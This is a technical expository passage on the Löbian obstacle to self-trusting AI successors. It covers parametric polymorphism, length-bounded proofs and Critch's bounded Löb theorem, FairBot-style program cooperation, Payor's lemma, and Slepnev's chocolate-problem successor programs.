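Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft includes a repaired version that makes each theory's trust in the next conditional. Let ψ(*n*) be "*n* does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC", and let Tₙ have the soundness schema for the next theory, conditional on ψ(*n*). A calculation settles ψ(*n*) for any particular *n*, so each theory can prove its own condition and use the schema. PA cannot prove that ψ(*n*) holds for every *n*, since that would prove ZFC consistent. T₀ can therefore no longer prove that raising the indices always works, because a proof in T₀ may rely on the calculations for any number of levels.

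The repaired theories are consistent, assuming that ZFC is. Suppose T₀ proved a contradiction. Its proof would have to use a false axiom, and the only axioms of T₀ that could be false are those granting conditional trust in T₁. Such an axiom is false only if ψ(0) holds and T₁ proves something false. T₁ must then have a false axiom too, which requires that ψ(1) holds, and so on up the sequence. So if T₀ is inconsistent, ψ(*n*) holds for every *n* and ZFC is consistent. A modest extension of PA can carry out this reasoning and could also check the contradiction in T₀, so it would prove that ZFC is consistent, which it is too weak to do.

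All of these theories contain PA, so the agents' strength never falls below PA's. But the theories also prove that ZFC is inconsistent, which is almost certainly false. T₀ can prove that if ψ(*n*) held for every *n*, the argument that makes the unrepaired T₀ inconsistent would go through. It therefore proves that ψ(*n*) fails for some *n*, which would mean that ZFC is inconsistent. Suppose a machine searches for a contradiction in ZFC and delivers the goal G if it finds one. An agent that reasons in T₀ can prove that switching the machine on will bring about G, so it may switch the machine on and wait forever.

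### An unspecified number of levels

Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism uses a condition too, but all of its axioms are true. (The name comes from programming, where it describes code that works in the same way for values of any type.) The theory, Tκ, adds to the language of PA a constant κ, which stands for the number of levels of trust that remain. No axiom gives its value. For each sentence φ, Tκ has this extra axiom:

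*If κ > 0 and Tκ proves φ, then φ′,*

where φ′ is φ with κ − 1 written in place of κ. As with the soundness schema, there is also a version for sentences with a variable.

We can prove by induction that these axioms are true of the ordinary natural numbers whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the extra axioms hold trivially because their condition fails. Now suppose all the axioms are true when κ is *n*. Then everything Tκ proves is also true when κ is *n*. Let κ be *n* + 1, so that κ − 1 is *n*. If Tκ proves φ, then φ is true when κ is *n*, which is what φ′ now expresses. So the extra axioms are also true when κ is *n* + 1.

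Löb's theorem does not make Tκ inconsistent, because Tκ cannot prove that κ > 0. Its axioms are also true when κ is 0. If Tκ could prove that κ > 0, it would prove "if Tκ proves φ, then φ" for every φ that does not mention κ, and the theorem would apply.

The chocolate problem shows how a line of agents can continue under this theory. Call a program a *0-winner* if it says yes to chocolate. For every *m*, call it an (*m* + 1)-winner if it says yes to chocolate and accepts only *m*-winners as successors. A winner in Slepnev's sense is then a program that is an *m*-winner for every *m*. Let Q be a program that says yes to chocolate and accepts Y if and only if Tκ proves "Y is a κ-winner". (Q has an oracle for Tκ where Slepnev's programs have one for PA.) Tκ can prove that Q itself is a κ-winner:

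1. If κ = 0, Q is a κ-winner because it says yes to chocolate.
2. If κ > 0, take any program Y that Q accepts. By Q's code, Tκ proves "Y is a κ-winner".
3. By the extra axiom, Y is a (κ − 1)-winner.
4. So Q says yes to chocolate and accepts only (κ − 1)-winners, which makes it a κ-winner.

Q therefore accepts a copy of itself, the copy accepts another copy, and so on indefinitely. Q also accepts faster or rearranged versions of itself, as long as Tκ can prove that they follow the same rule, and it accepts all three of the simple winners on Slepnev's list. It never accepts a loser, because the theorems of Tκ are true for every value of κ, so any program that Q accepts is an *n*-winner for every *n* and therefore a winner.

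Every agent in this line uses the same theory. κ decreases only in the parent's reasoning, where whatever the child has proved about κ holds of κ − 1. Unlike the constants in Weaver's chain of agents, κ can be an ordinary number, so Fallenstein's theory is true in the standard sense, and the parent agent concludes something about the child's behaviour rather than about what is assertible.

The version in the draft concerns actions, and safety for κ steps replaces being a κ-winner. A child acts only on a proof that its action is safe for κ steps. If κ > 0, the parent may conclude that the child's action is safe for κ − 1 steps, and the step in which the parent builds the child brings the total to κ.

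This works only for goals of the right form. When κ is 0, the parent cannot use the child's proofs and has to establish its claim alone. That is easy for a goal such as "nobody ever refuses chocolate", because the case κ = 0 concerns only the parent's own answer. It is impossible for "somebody presses the button at some time" if the parent wants to leave the pressing to the child. From the child's proof that somebody will press, the parent can conclude only that if κ > 0, somebody will press. It cannot prove that κ > 0, so it presses the button itself. Changing the goal to "somebody presses within κ steps" makes no difference, because when κ is 0 the press has to come now. The procrastination paradox therefore does not return, but the parent also cannot leave the button to a child that will decide for itself when to press.

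Yudkowsky and Herreshoff present the construction as a technical success, not as a plausible set of beliefs for an agent. It is unclear what κ would represent to the agent, or what it would mean for a rational agent to believe Tκ. For example, people outside can prove that Q is a winner, but Q's own theory proves only that Q is a κ-winner. That theory cannot rule out that κ is 0, in which case the claim covers nothing beyond Q's own answer to chocolate. This does no harm to an agent that only needs permission to act. But an agent weighing a small gain now against a disaster in a thousand steps would need some idea of how large κ is, and Tκ does not provide one.

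Fallenstein first tried the trick in a forum post, *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, on a toy version of the problem of how an AI can replace itself without giving up any mathematics. A reader found a fault in her proof, and she replaced it with the induction argument given above. In her toy problem, an unreliable module proposes rewrites, and the AI adopts only those that pass a test stated in the new theory, so the quality of the proposals does not affect safety. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* lists a later version, from May 2014, that uses transfinite levels. According to review notes published by Open Philanthropy, a related technique called model polymorphism passed peer review for a conference on general AI the same year.

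### Trusting only short proofs

Limiting the length of proofs has the attraction that PA needs no new axioms or symbols. Write □ₙφ for "φ has a proof in PA of at most *n* symbols". For any fixed *n* and φ, PA proves □ₙφ → φ, even when it does not prove φ. The reason is that there are only finitely many texts of at most *n* symbols:

- If one of them is a proof of φ, then PA proves φ, and therefore proves the conditional.
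- If none of them is, PA can go through them all and confirm this. It then proves that □ₙφ is false, and a conditional whose condition is false is true.

This does not conflict with Löb's theorem, which is about proofs of any length. For those, the check in the second case would never end.

A parent has to cover all of the child's possible actions at once, and the same reasoning applies here. A proof that *a* is safe has to name *a*, so proofs of at most *n* symbols can only be about the finitely many actions whose names fit into *n* symbols. PA therefore also proves "for every action *a*, if there is a proof of at most *n* symbols that *a* is safe, then *a* is safe". This lets a parent that reasons in PA approve a child that reasons in PA, as long as the child's checker rejects every proof longer than *n* symbols.

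Going through all the texts is infeasible in practice, because even a two-symbol alphabet gives 2ⁿ texts of length *n*, or about 10³⁰¹ for *n* = 1,000. The method also breaks the Vingean principle, since the parent would search all of the child's possible proofs to find out which actions the child could ever justify. A useful limit on length needs a shorter proof that does not list the cases.

### What the check costs

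Logicians have studied almost exactly this question, though usually about consistency. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) defines the finite consistency statement for a theory T and a number *n*, written here as Con(T, *n*), as "there are no proofs of contradiction in T with at most *n* symbols". PA proves Con(PA, *n*) for any given *n*, again by a finite check if by no other means, and the question is how long the shortest proof is.

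An answer for consistency also gives one for soundness. Suppose PA + ¬φ proves Con(PA + ¬φ, *n*) with a proof of moderate length. A short proof of φ in PA would immediately yield a contradiction in PA + ¬φ, so PA + ¬φ also proves, with a proof of nearly the same length, that φ has no proof much shorter than *n*. PA therefore proves "if φ is false, then φ has no proof of that length", which is equivalent to "if φ has a proof of that length, then φ".

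Pudlák (2016) reports in *Incompleteness in the finite domain* that Harvey Friedman raised the question in 1979 and proved that the shortest proof of Con(T, *n*) in T has at least *n*^ε symbols, for some ε > 0 that depends on T. Friedman's argument adapts Gödel's, using a sentence D that means "I have no proof in T of at most *n* symbols". If D had such a proof, T could also prove that the proof exists, which would refute D and make T inconsistent. So if T is consistent, D is true and any proof of it in T has more than *n* symbols. But D follows by a short argument from a finite consistency statement, so that statement cannot have a very short proof either.

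Friedman also asked whether proofs of polynomial length exist, meaning proofs whose length is at most a constant times some fixed power of *n*. Pudlák showed that they do for a class of theories that includes PA and the usual set theory. His proof uses partial definitions of truth. PA cannot define truth for all of its own sentences, but it can define truth for sentences up to any fixed complexity, and a proof of *n* symbols contains only sentences of limited complexity. PA can therefore prove that the axioms in such a proof are true and that each rule of inference preserves truth, so the last line is not 0 = 1. By the same argument, if the last line is "*a* is safe", it is true. The argument covers all the child's proofs at once, without listing them, so it satisfies the Vingean principle.

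If the rules allow a proof to introduce a name for something it has shown to exist, the lower bound rises to roughly *n*/log² *n*. With the same rule, the upper bound falls to a constant multiple of *n* for theories that have finitely many axioms and can encode sequences, so the two bounds almost meet for these theories. PA has infinitely many axioms, because it has a separate induction axiom for each property, so only the polynomial upper bound applies to it.

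These costs change sharply when the parent and the child use different theories:

| Parent's theory | Child's theory | Length of the parent's proof of Con(child's theory, *n*) |
|---|---|---|
| PA + "PA is consistent" | PA | about log *n* |
| PA | PA | at least *n*^ε, at most polynomial in *n* |
| PA | PA + "PA is slowly consistent" | at most polynomial in *n* |
| PA | PA + "PA is consistent" | longer than any polynomial, if a conjecture of Pudlák's is correct |

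The proofs in the first row are short because the parent already has the general statement and only needs to put in a value for *n*, which takes about log *n* digits to write. Pudlák points out that Gödel's second theorem follows from the contrast with the second row. If a theory proved its own consistency, it could prove each finite consistency statement in about log *n* symbols, which Friedman's lower bound rules out.

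The lower rows matter for an agent that wants a successor stronger than itself. In the unbounded setting, the agent could not trust such a successor. With a limit on proof length it can in principle, because any true finite consistency statement can be proved by enumeration. Pudlák conjectures that there is no efficient way to do this when the successor's theory proves the agent's theory consistent. The conjecture is plausible but far from settled, and proving a closely related one would also prove P ≠ NP.

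Short proofs are nonetheless enough to check the finite consistency of some stronger theories. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* proves that PA has polynomial-length proofs of the finite consistency of PA together with a consistency statement that is weaker than the usual one but still unprovable in PA. Pavel Hrubeš found a more general example, which Pudlák reports. For a wide class of theories, there is a true sentence that the theory does not prove, and that can even be unprovable in a given stronger theory, yet adding it to the first theory keeps the finite consistency proofs polynomial in length. So a parent could sometimes approve a slightly stronger child using proofs of manageable length, though only up to a fixed length of the child's proofs.

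The value of a bounded guarantee depends on the length of the proof needed to establish it. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) describes a sceptic, Ulphia, who finds only finite statements meaningful and accepts only a system weaker than PA. If the conjectured lower bounds hold, any proof she accepts will rule out only contradictions in PA that are much shorter than the proof itself, so she may reasonably keep looking for longer ones. A parent that uses a million-symbol proof to certify a child for proofs of a thousand symbols is in a similar position, but its guarantee is more useful because the child may act many thousands of times, each time on a new proof, under the same certificate.

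### A budget that shrinks

In a line of such agents, the proof length that each agent can certify for its successor still shrinks. Suppose that proving a child reliable for proofs of up to *n* symbols takes *n*² symbols, and that the first agent can handle proofs of up to 1,000,000 symbols. It can certify its child for proofs of at most 1,000 symbols, since 1,000² is 1,000,000. The child can certify the grandchild for at most 31, since 32² is already 1,024, and the grandchild can certify its own child for at most 5. No real proof that an action is safe fits into five symbols, so the third successor can't be trusted to prove any action safe.

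A bigger initial budget barely helps. Starting from 1,000,000,000,000 symbols adds one generation, because the first child then has the 1,000,000 with which the previous line began. The outcome depends heavily on the exponent in the proof length. If the required proof took 2*n* symbols, the budget would halve each time, and a line that started at 1,000,000 would last for about twenty generations. Since *n*/log² *n* is less than *n*, the lower bounds do not even exclude a proof slightly shorter than *n*, which would let the budget stay level, but the upper bounds do not show that such a proof exists.

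The agents in this line all keep the same axioms, unlike those in the hierarchy PA+*n*. But they still lose strength, because the limit on proof length tightens and later agents cannot use some arguments that earlier ones could. A parent would avoid this loss if a single fixed amount of extra proof length let it trust its child at every length.

There is a general recipe for the certificates, but it does not make this possible. *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020) describes a procedure that takes a number *n* and quickly writes out a proof in T of Con(T, *n*). Even a very weak theory of arithmetic can prove that the procedure works for every *n*, so T proves "for every *n*, T proves Con(T, *n*)". The parent needs "for every *n*, Con(T, *n*)", which is the statement that T is consistent. To derive this, T would have to infer that each Con(T, *n*) is true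 from the fact that it is provable in T, and T lacks that step. The parent therefore knows that it can produce a certificate for any length, but it still has to produce each one separately.

The recipe is unavailable if the child's theory is stronger in the way Pudlák's conjecture concerns. Let T⁺ be T together with the statement that T is consistent. A program can list proofs in T of Con(T⁺, *n*) for *n* = 1, 2, 3 and so on, by brute force if necessary. But *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* shows that not even T⁺ can prove that a given program does this for every *n*. Since T⁺ has the consistency of T as an axiom, it can prove that statements of this simple kind are true if T proves them. If T⁺ could also prove that the program never fails, it could prove Con(T⁺, *n*) for every *n*, and hence its own consistency.

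### Löb's theorem with bounded proofs

Critch (2016), then a researcher at MIRI, showed that the difficulty remains when proofs are limited in length, as they must be for a real machine to search them, by proving a version of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs. The theorem concerns a family of statements p(*k*), one for each number *k*, and a limit f(*k*) on the length of the proofs that may support each of them. Here *k* could be an agent's computing budget and p(*k*) a claim about what the agent with that budget will do.

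The limit must leave enough room for proofs to refer to *k* and to other proofs. Writing *k* in binary takes about lg *k* digits, where lg is the base-2 logarithm, so a number around a million takes 20. Critch uses a function E to bound the length of proofs about other proofs. If a statement has a proof of *m* symbols, then E(*m*) symbols are enough to prove that it has a proof of that length. Critch estimates that E is roughly linear, so the number of symbols needed is roughly proportional to *m*.

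Let S be PA or a suitable extension of it. The theorem is as follows.

*Let f be an increasing computable function that grows faster than E(c · lg k) for every constant c. Suppose that, for some number k₁, S proves: for every k > k₁, if p(k) has a proof in S of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k). Then there is a number k₂ such that S proves: for every k > k₂, p(k).*

If E is linear, f only has to grow faster than lg *k*, so f(*k*) = *k*, √*k* and (lg *k*)² all qualify. If p(*k*) is the same statement for every *k*, Löb's original theorem already applies, because every proof has some length and trusting the statement at all the limits f(*k*) amounts to trusting it without a limit. The new theorem adds families in which p(*k*) changes with *k* and S trusts only proofs of length up to f(*k*) in each case.

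The proof relies on bounded counterparts of the derivability conditions:

- Proofs of "if φ then χ" and of φ, with *a* and *b* symbols, combine into a proof of χ with *a* + *b* symbols plus a constant.
- If "for every *k*, φ(*k*)" has a proof of *m* symbols, then each φ(*k*) has a proof of *m* symbols plus a constant multiple of lg *k*.
- If φ has a proof of *m* symbols, then "φ has a proof of at most *m* symbols" has a proof of at most E(*m*) symbols.
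- S proves the previous condition, and does not merely satisfy it.

The argument also needs a second limit, g(*k*), that grows faster than lg *k* but slowly enough for E(g(*k*)) to stay well below f(*k*). The growth condition on f ensures that such a g exists. For instance, if E is linear and f(*k*) is *k*, g(*k*) can be √*k*. The diagonal construction then gives a sentence L(*k*) for each *k* that is equivalent in S to A(*k*) → p(*k*), where A(*k*) is the statement "L(*k*) has a proof of at most g(*k*) symbols". For every sufficiently large *k*, the reasoning in S then goes as follows.

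1. One proof establishes the equivalence for all *k*. So for each *k*, L(*k*) → (A(*k*) → p(*k*)) has a proof whose length is at most a constant multiple of lg *k*.
2. Suppose A(*k*). Then L(*k*) has a proof of at most g(*k*) symbols, and joining it to the proof from line 1 gives a proof of A(*k*) → p(*k*) that is only slightly longer.
3. A(*k*) itself has a proof of at most E(g(*k*)) symbols.
4. Joining the proofs from lines 2 and 3 gives a proof of p(*k*). Its length is g(*k*) + E(g(*k*)) plus a multiple of lg *k*, which is less than f(*k*).
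5. By the supposition of the theorem, p(*k*) is true.
6. Lines 2 to 5 have derived p(*k*) from A(*k*). So A(*k*) → p(*k*), and therefore L(*k*).
7. The reasoning up to line 6 is one proof that covers all large *k*. So each L(*k*) has a proof whose length is at most a multiple of lg *k*, which is less than g(*k*). This establishes A(*k*).
8. By lines 6 and 7, p(*k*) is true.

This is Löb's argument with the proof lengths included. Lengths matter only at line 4, where the proof of p(*k*) must fit under f(*k*), and at line 7, where the proof of L(*k*) must fit under g(*k*). Both conditions hold once *k* is large enough. The threshold k₂ is a definite number. If S proved only that some threshold exists, a programmer would not know that any particular machine was past it.

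Suppose a parent wants to trust a child with a budget of *k* symbols, for every *k*. Let p(*k*) be "everything the child with budget *k* does is safe", and suppose p(*k*) is false for arbitrarily large *k*. If S is sound, it cannot prove p(*k*) for all large *k*, so by Critch's theorem it cannot prove the general statement that short proofs of p(*k*) are reliable. It can still prove each instance of that statement. With a single general proof, each instance would take about lg *k* symbols, while the known way of proving instances one at a time takes a number of symbols polynomial in the length of the proofs to be trusted. Bounding proof length therefore lets the parent establish trust case by case with longer proofs, but the Löbian obstacle still rules out uniform trust with short proofs.

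In a post on the result, *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch concludes that the strange behaviour of agents that reason about their own proofs is not due to infinite computing resources. He also suspects that the phenomenon extends beyond formal logic, though the theorem does not show this. Critch published the result in a peer-reviewed journal as *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (2019), where he presents it as applying to formal verification software and theorem provers, which always work within resource limits.

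The theorem can also help an agent. When p(*k*) describes what an agent will do, its programmer can make "if p(*k*) has a short proof, then p(*k*)" true by writing the agent to search for such a proof and make p(*k*) true if it finds one. S can then prove the theorem's supposition from the agent's code alone, without trusting anything, and p(*k*) follows for every large enough budget. Ahrenbach contrasts this use of Löb's theorem with his own logics, which avoid the theorem, and Critch uses it to make bounded programs cooperate.

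## Proving what another agent will do instead of proving its reasoning sound

Programs that search for proofs about each other's actions can use Löb's theorem to reach agreement. The standard setting is the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Suppose each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting then earns one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. If both players defect for this reason, they get 1 point each, although they could have had 2 by cooperating.

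If the players are programs and each receives the other's source code before it moves, a program can make its cooperation depend on what the other will do. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues) calls a program *unexploitable* if it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. DefectBot, which always defects, is unexploitable, but two DefectBots get only 1 point each. The aim is to write unexploitable programs that also cooperate with each other.

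### CliqueBot and FairBot

McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988 independently found the same solution. Their program, now known as CliqueBot, cooperates if the opponent's source code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Like its counterpart in the chocolate problem, which accepts only exact copies of itself, CliqueBot rejects equivalent programs that are written differently. Howard wrote his version in BASIC and McAfee wrote his as a formula of recursion theory, so the two would have defected against each other. A list of other acceptable programs helps a little, but the designers of any two cooperating programs must still have anticipated each other's code.

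FairBot bases its decision on what the opponent does instead of how the opponent's code is written. It cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and it defects otherwise. Like the programs in the chocolate problem, FairBot has an oracle for PA. If PA is sound, FairBot is unexploitable, because it cooperates only when PA proves that the opponent does too.

Löb's theorem shows that two FairBots cooperate with each other. This is not obvious from their rule, because they cooperate if PA proves that they cooperate and defect if it does not, and either outcome seems consistent. Let φ be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".

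1. If PA proves φ, FairBot finds that its opponent provably cooperates, so it cooperates. PA can verify this by reading FairBot's code, so PA ⊢ □φ → φ.
2. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ φ.
3. The proof that FairBot is looking for therefore exists, and both programs cooperate.

The sentence φ is equivalent to □φ, so it is an example of the kind Henkin asked about. LaVictoire and colleagues credit the result to Slepnev, who proved it in an unpublished 2012 draft.

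The argument also works for two FairBots with different code. Let A be "the first cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". From their code, PA proves □B → A and □A → B. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B, so PA also proves □(A and B) → (A and B). By Löb's theorem, PA then proves "A and B".

The programs can be in different languages and can even search for proofs in different theories. They still cooperate if both theories contain a common theory in which the argument works, and that common theory can prove that both contain it. For example, a FairBot that uses PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent" still cooperates with one that uses PA plus "PA is consistent". However, the FairBot with the inconsistency axiom can be exploited. If its opponent cooperates when PA is inconsistent and defects otherwise, this FairBot proves that the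 opponent will cooperate, and so cooperates itself, but the opponent defects.

### Why the theorem helps here

In both settings Löb's theorem turns a proof of □φ → φ into a proof of φ. A parent that wants to trust its child needs □φ → φ for every sentence of the form "*a* is safe", including those about actions that would wreck its goal. Neither agent can make the sentences about harmful actions true, so a theory that proved □φ → φ for them would also prove that those actions are safe. Two FairBots need only one conditional, about their own cooperation. PA proves it from their code without assuming that PA is sound, because the programs make φ true when they find a proof of it. Löb's theorem then makes φ provable, which is harmless because φ is the outcome their designers want.

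The obstacle returns when PA has to prove that FairBot is unexploitable. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA does not prove that DefectBot cooperates. PA refutes "DefectBot cooperates", so it could prove this sentence only if it were inconsistent. To prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, PA would therefore have to prove its own consistency.

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everybody, and so gets 2 points where it could have had 3 by defecting. LaVictoire and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this loss. It cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot and PrudentBot do defect against DefectBot, but PA cannot prove this, so PrudentBot looks for the second proof in a stronger theory, PA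 together with the statement that PA is consistent. It then cooperates with FairBots and with its own copies. If it used PA for both proofs, it would defect against its copies.

### FairBots with a limited search

No real program has an oracle for PA, so a usable FairBot must limit its search for proofs. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, write such a program in Python and call it DUPOC(*k*), for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It goes through every text of up to *k* characters in alphabetical order, cooperates if one of them proves that the opponent cooperates with it, and defects if none does.

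Against its own copy, DUPOC(*k*) cooperates only if it first finds a proof that it cooperates. Such a proof might seem to need a description of a proof search, which would itself describe another proof search, and so on. An endless series of descriptions could not fit in *k* characters, so one might expect both programs to defect.

Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem shows that DUPOC(*k*) and its copy cooperate when *k* is large enough. Let p(*k*) be the statement "DUPOC(*k*) cooperates with its copy", and let the limit f(*k*) on proof length be *k*, which grows fast enough if E is roughly linear. S proves from the program's code that if p(*k*) has a proof of at most *k* symbols, then p(*k*) is true. By the theorem, S therefore proves p(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold. For large *k*, this proof is well under *k* symbols long.

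Nobody knows how high the threshold is. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists finding an explicit value for one specific proof system as an open problem. He suggests starting with a weak system and two given programs, and recording the smallest *k* at which they cooperate. An alphabetical search also takes a number of steps exponential in *k*, so the result establishes what these programs would do but doesn't offer a practical way to run them. Critch and colleagues expect the result to carry over to provers that search more cleverly.

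Löb's theorem can lead to mutual defection as well as mutual cooperation, because it makes these programs take whichever action their code makes conditional on a proof. Critch and colleagues also define CUPOD(*k*), for "cooperate unless proof of defection", which defects if it finds a proof of at most *k* characters that the opponent defects against it. With a small *k*, CUPOD is more generous than DUPOC. CUPOD(10) cooperates even with DefectBot, because no proof about DefectBot fits into ten characters. But for large *k* two CUPODs defect against each other, because the argument for DUPOC also works with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged.

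Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, settled what happens when DUPOC(*k*) meets CUPOD(*k*), which Critch and colleagues had left open. The question is hard because each program would have to prove, in *k* characters, that the other's search of the same length fails. Checking every candidate proof would establish this, but writing out that check may well take more than *k* characters. Duclaux and colleagues avoid this problem with a symmetry argument. Their proof system has a name for each of the two actions and treats the names alike, so swapping them throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The swap also turns DUPOC into CUPOD, so either both programs find the proof they want or neither does. If both did, DUPOC would cooperate and CUPOD would defect, which cannot happen if the proof system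 is sound. Therefore neither finds a proof, and DUPOC defects while CUPOD cooperates, for every *k*.

Duclaux and colleagues used the proof assistant Lean to check this result and the cooperation of two DUPOCs. As with FairBot, the soundness of the programs' proof system still comes from mathematics outside that system.

### Payor's lemma

Programs can also reach this kind of agreement without Löb's theorem. Let *x* be "everyone in the group cooperates". *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (Critch, 2023) reads □*x* → *x* as "the group is trustworthy", meaning that if the group provably cooperates, it does cooperate. Suppose each member cooperates if PA proves that the group is trustworthy. PA can then prove from the members' code that □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*. Payor's lemma, which has a six-line proof, states that if T ⊢ □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, then T ⊢ *x*.

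1. *x* → (□*x* → *x*), since a conditional with a true conclusion is true.
2. □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*), from line 1 by the first two derivability conditions.
3. □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, by supposition.
4. □*x* → *x*, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□*x* → *x*), from line 4 by the first condition.
6. *x*, from lines 3 and 5.

At line 4, Löb's theorem would already give *x*. The lemma reaches the same conclusion by using the supposition a second time. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb’s Theorem* points out that the proof needs no special self-referential sentence like the L in Löb's argument, because the members' rules already make *x* refer to its own provability. However, the lemma needs a stronger supposition than Löb's theorem does. The code of two FairBots gives □*x* → *x* directly, but not the statement on line 3.

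The proof also does not use the third derivability condition, □φ → □□φ. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* observes that the lemma therefore holds in every normal modal logic, that is, for any box that satisfies the first two conditions. This includes belief operators without positive introspection, the property Ahrenbach drops to escape Löb's theorem.

Members of such a group are as hard to exploit as FairBots. A member cooperates only if PA proves □*x* → *x*. By Löb's theorem, PA then also proves *x*, so if PA is sound, everyone cooperates. Löb's theorem is still useful for showing that the programs are safe, although they can cooperate without it.

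### Accepting a successor for Löbian reasons

In *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, Slepnev compares the three simple winners of the chocolate problem to strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Refusing every successor is like always defecting, accepting only exact copies is like being a CliqueBot, and accepting any successor that PA proves to be a winner is like simulating the opponent. None of the three corresponds to FairBot, so he looks for a program that does.

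His first attempt is a program X that takes the chocolate and accepts Y if PA proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". X accepts itself, since "if X is a winner, then X is a winner" is trivial, and it accepts every program that PA proves to be a winner. But it also accepts every other program. For any program Y, let φ be the conditional "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner".

1. Suppose PA proves φ. By its own rule, X accepts Y.
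2. A winner accepts only winners. So given that X accepts Y, if X is a winner, Y is a winner. This is φ.
3. PA can carry out these two steps itself, so PA ⊢ □φ → φ.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ φ, and X accepts Y.

The argument uses no fact about Y, so X accepts even a program that refuses chocolate. X is therefore a loser, and φ is true because its condition is false. As with FairBot, the program's response to a proof makes the proved statement true, but X does this by becoming a loser. PA has proved nothing false, so the problem is the statement that X looks for.

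Slepnev's repair is to count steps. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, in three if it accepts a program that loses in two, and so on. (One commenter took the steps to be steps of computation, in which case a program could run X to completion, then refuse the chocolate, and claim to have lost later than X. Slepnev clarified that he was counting successors.) The repaired X takes the chocolate and accepts Y if PA proves this statement:

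*For every n, if X cannot lose within n steps, then Y cannot lose within n steps.*

Slepnev describes the condition as requiring X not to move towards losing. X still accepts itself and every program that PA proves to be a winner, and it also accepts modified versions of itself if PA can prove that the changes do not bring losing closer. The argument that ruined the first attempt no longer works. If X accepts Y and X cannot lose within *n* steps, it follows only that Y cannot lose within *n* − 1 steps, because accepting Y takes one step. PA would need the full *n* steps to derive □φ → φ for the new statement.

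The proof that X is a winner starts from the fact that X takes the chocolate, so it cannot lose within one step. Let Y be any program that X accepts. PA proves that Y does no worse than X, so if PA is sound, Y cannot lose within one step either. Then X cannot lose within two steps. By soundness again, Y cannot lose within two steps, so X cannot lose within three. The argument continues for every number of steps, using soundness each time. Outside observers who trust PA can accept it, but it cannot be carried out in PA.

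Wei Dai suggested another rule, which Slepnev reports in the comments. This version of X takes the chocolate, and it accepts Y if PA proves that Y takes the chocolate and accepts only programs that X accepts. If PA is sound, every program X accepts takes the chocolate and accepts only programs that X would accept, so every program in a line of successors starting with X takes the chocolate. This X is therefore a winner too, and it accepts itself.

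Under Wei Dai's rule, Löb's theorem guarantees that X accepts the simple program that accepts only exact copies of itself. X accepts this program if PA proves that it takes the chocolate, which is trivial, and that X accepts every program it accepts. Since it accepts only itself, the second condition is just that X accepts it. "X accepts the copying program" is therefore equivalent to its own provability, so by Löb's theorem it is provable and true. But X rejects any successor that accepts even one program X would refuse, however good that program is. Slepnev reports finding a program that his own rule accepts and Wei Dai's does not, but leaves it as a puzzle for readers.

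### Proving that a proof will exist

*Working through a small tiling result* changes the definition of a good successor. The original proof-based program P, which accepts whatever PA proves to be a winner, rejects a copy of itself because PA cannot prove that every program it proves to be a winner does win. Payor requires only a proof that whenever a successor appears, there will be a proof that it is good. He credits the idea to Giles, an earlier forum contributor.

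Call a program *good* if it takes the chocolate and PA proves, of every program it accepts, that this program is good. The definition is circular, but the word "good" recurs only inside a statement about what PA proves, and Gödel's diagonal construction allows that. Now let N be a program that takes the chocolate and accepts Y if PA proves that Y is good. N accepts itself if PA proves that N is good, and given N's code this comes down to one line:

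*For every Y, if PA proves that Y is good, then PA proves that Y is good.*

This is a tautology, so N accepts its own copy. The argument never infers that a statement is true from the fact that PA proves it, and it uses neither Löb's theorem nor any new axiom.

If PA is sound, every good program is a winner. A good program takes the chocolate and accepts only successors that PA proves are good. By soundness, those successors are good, so they do the same. This reasoning also applies to every later successor. As with Slepnev's program, the argument assumes PA's soundness from outside PA.

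N also accepts P, although P cannot accept itself. P takes the chocolate, so P is good if the following statement S holds: for every Y, if PA proves that Y is a winner, then PA proves that Y is good. Payor sketches a proof of S by Löb's theorem. The proof requires that whenever a program accepts a successor, PA can prove that it does. PA can do this for programs that accept after a finite calculation or a successful search for a proof.

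1. Suppose that PA proves S, and that PA proves Y to be a winner.
2. If Y accepts a program Z, PA can prove that it does. Since winners accept only winners, PA can then prove that Z is a winner.
3. PA can verify step 2 for every Z at once. Using S, it concludes that every program Y accepts is provably good.
4. PA also proves that Y takes the chocolate, so it proves that Y is good. This establishes S.

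So PA proves □S → S, and by Löb's theorem it proves S. P is therefore provably good, and N accepts it. The same statement shows that N accepts every successor P would accept, so replacing P with N loses nothing.

N refuses some successors that it should accept. Let R be a program that takes the chocolate and accepts Y if PA proves that PA proves that Y is good. If PA is sound, R accepts only good programs. For N to accept R, PA would have to prove that, for every Y, if PA proves that PA proves that Y is good, then PA proves that Y is good. Let Y be a program that refuses chocolate, so that "Y is good" is equivalent in PA to 0 = 1. PA would then prove □□(0 = 1) → □(0 = 1). By Löb's theorem, it would also prove □(0 = 1), the statement that PA is inconsistent. A sound theory does not prove that, so N refuses R.

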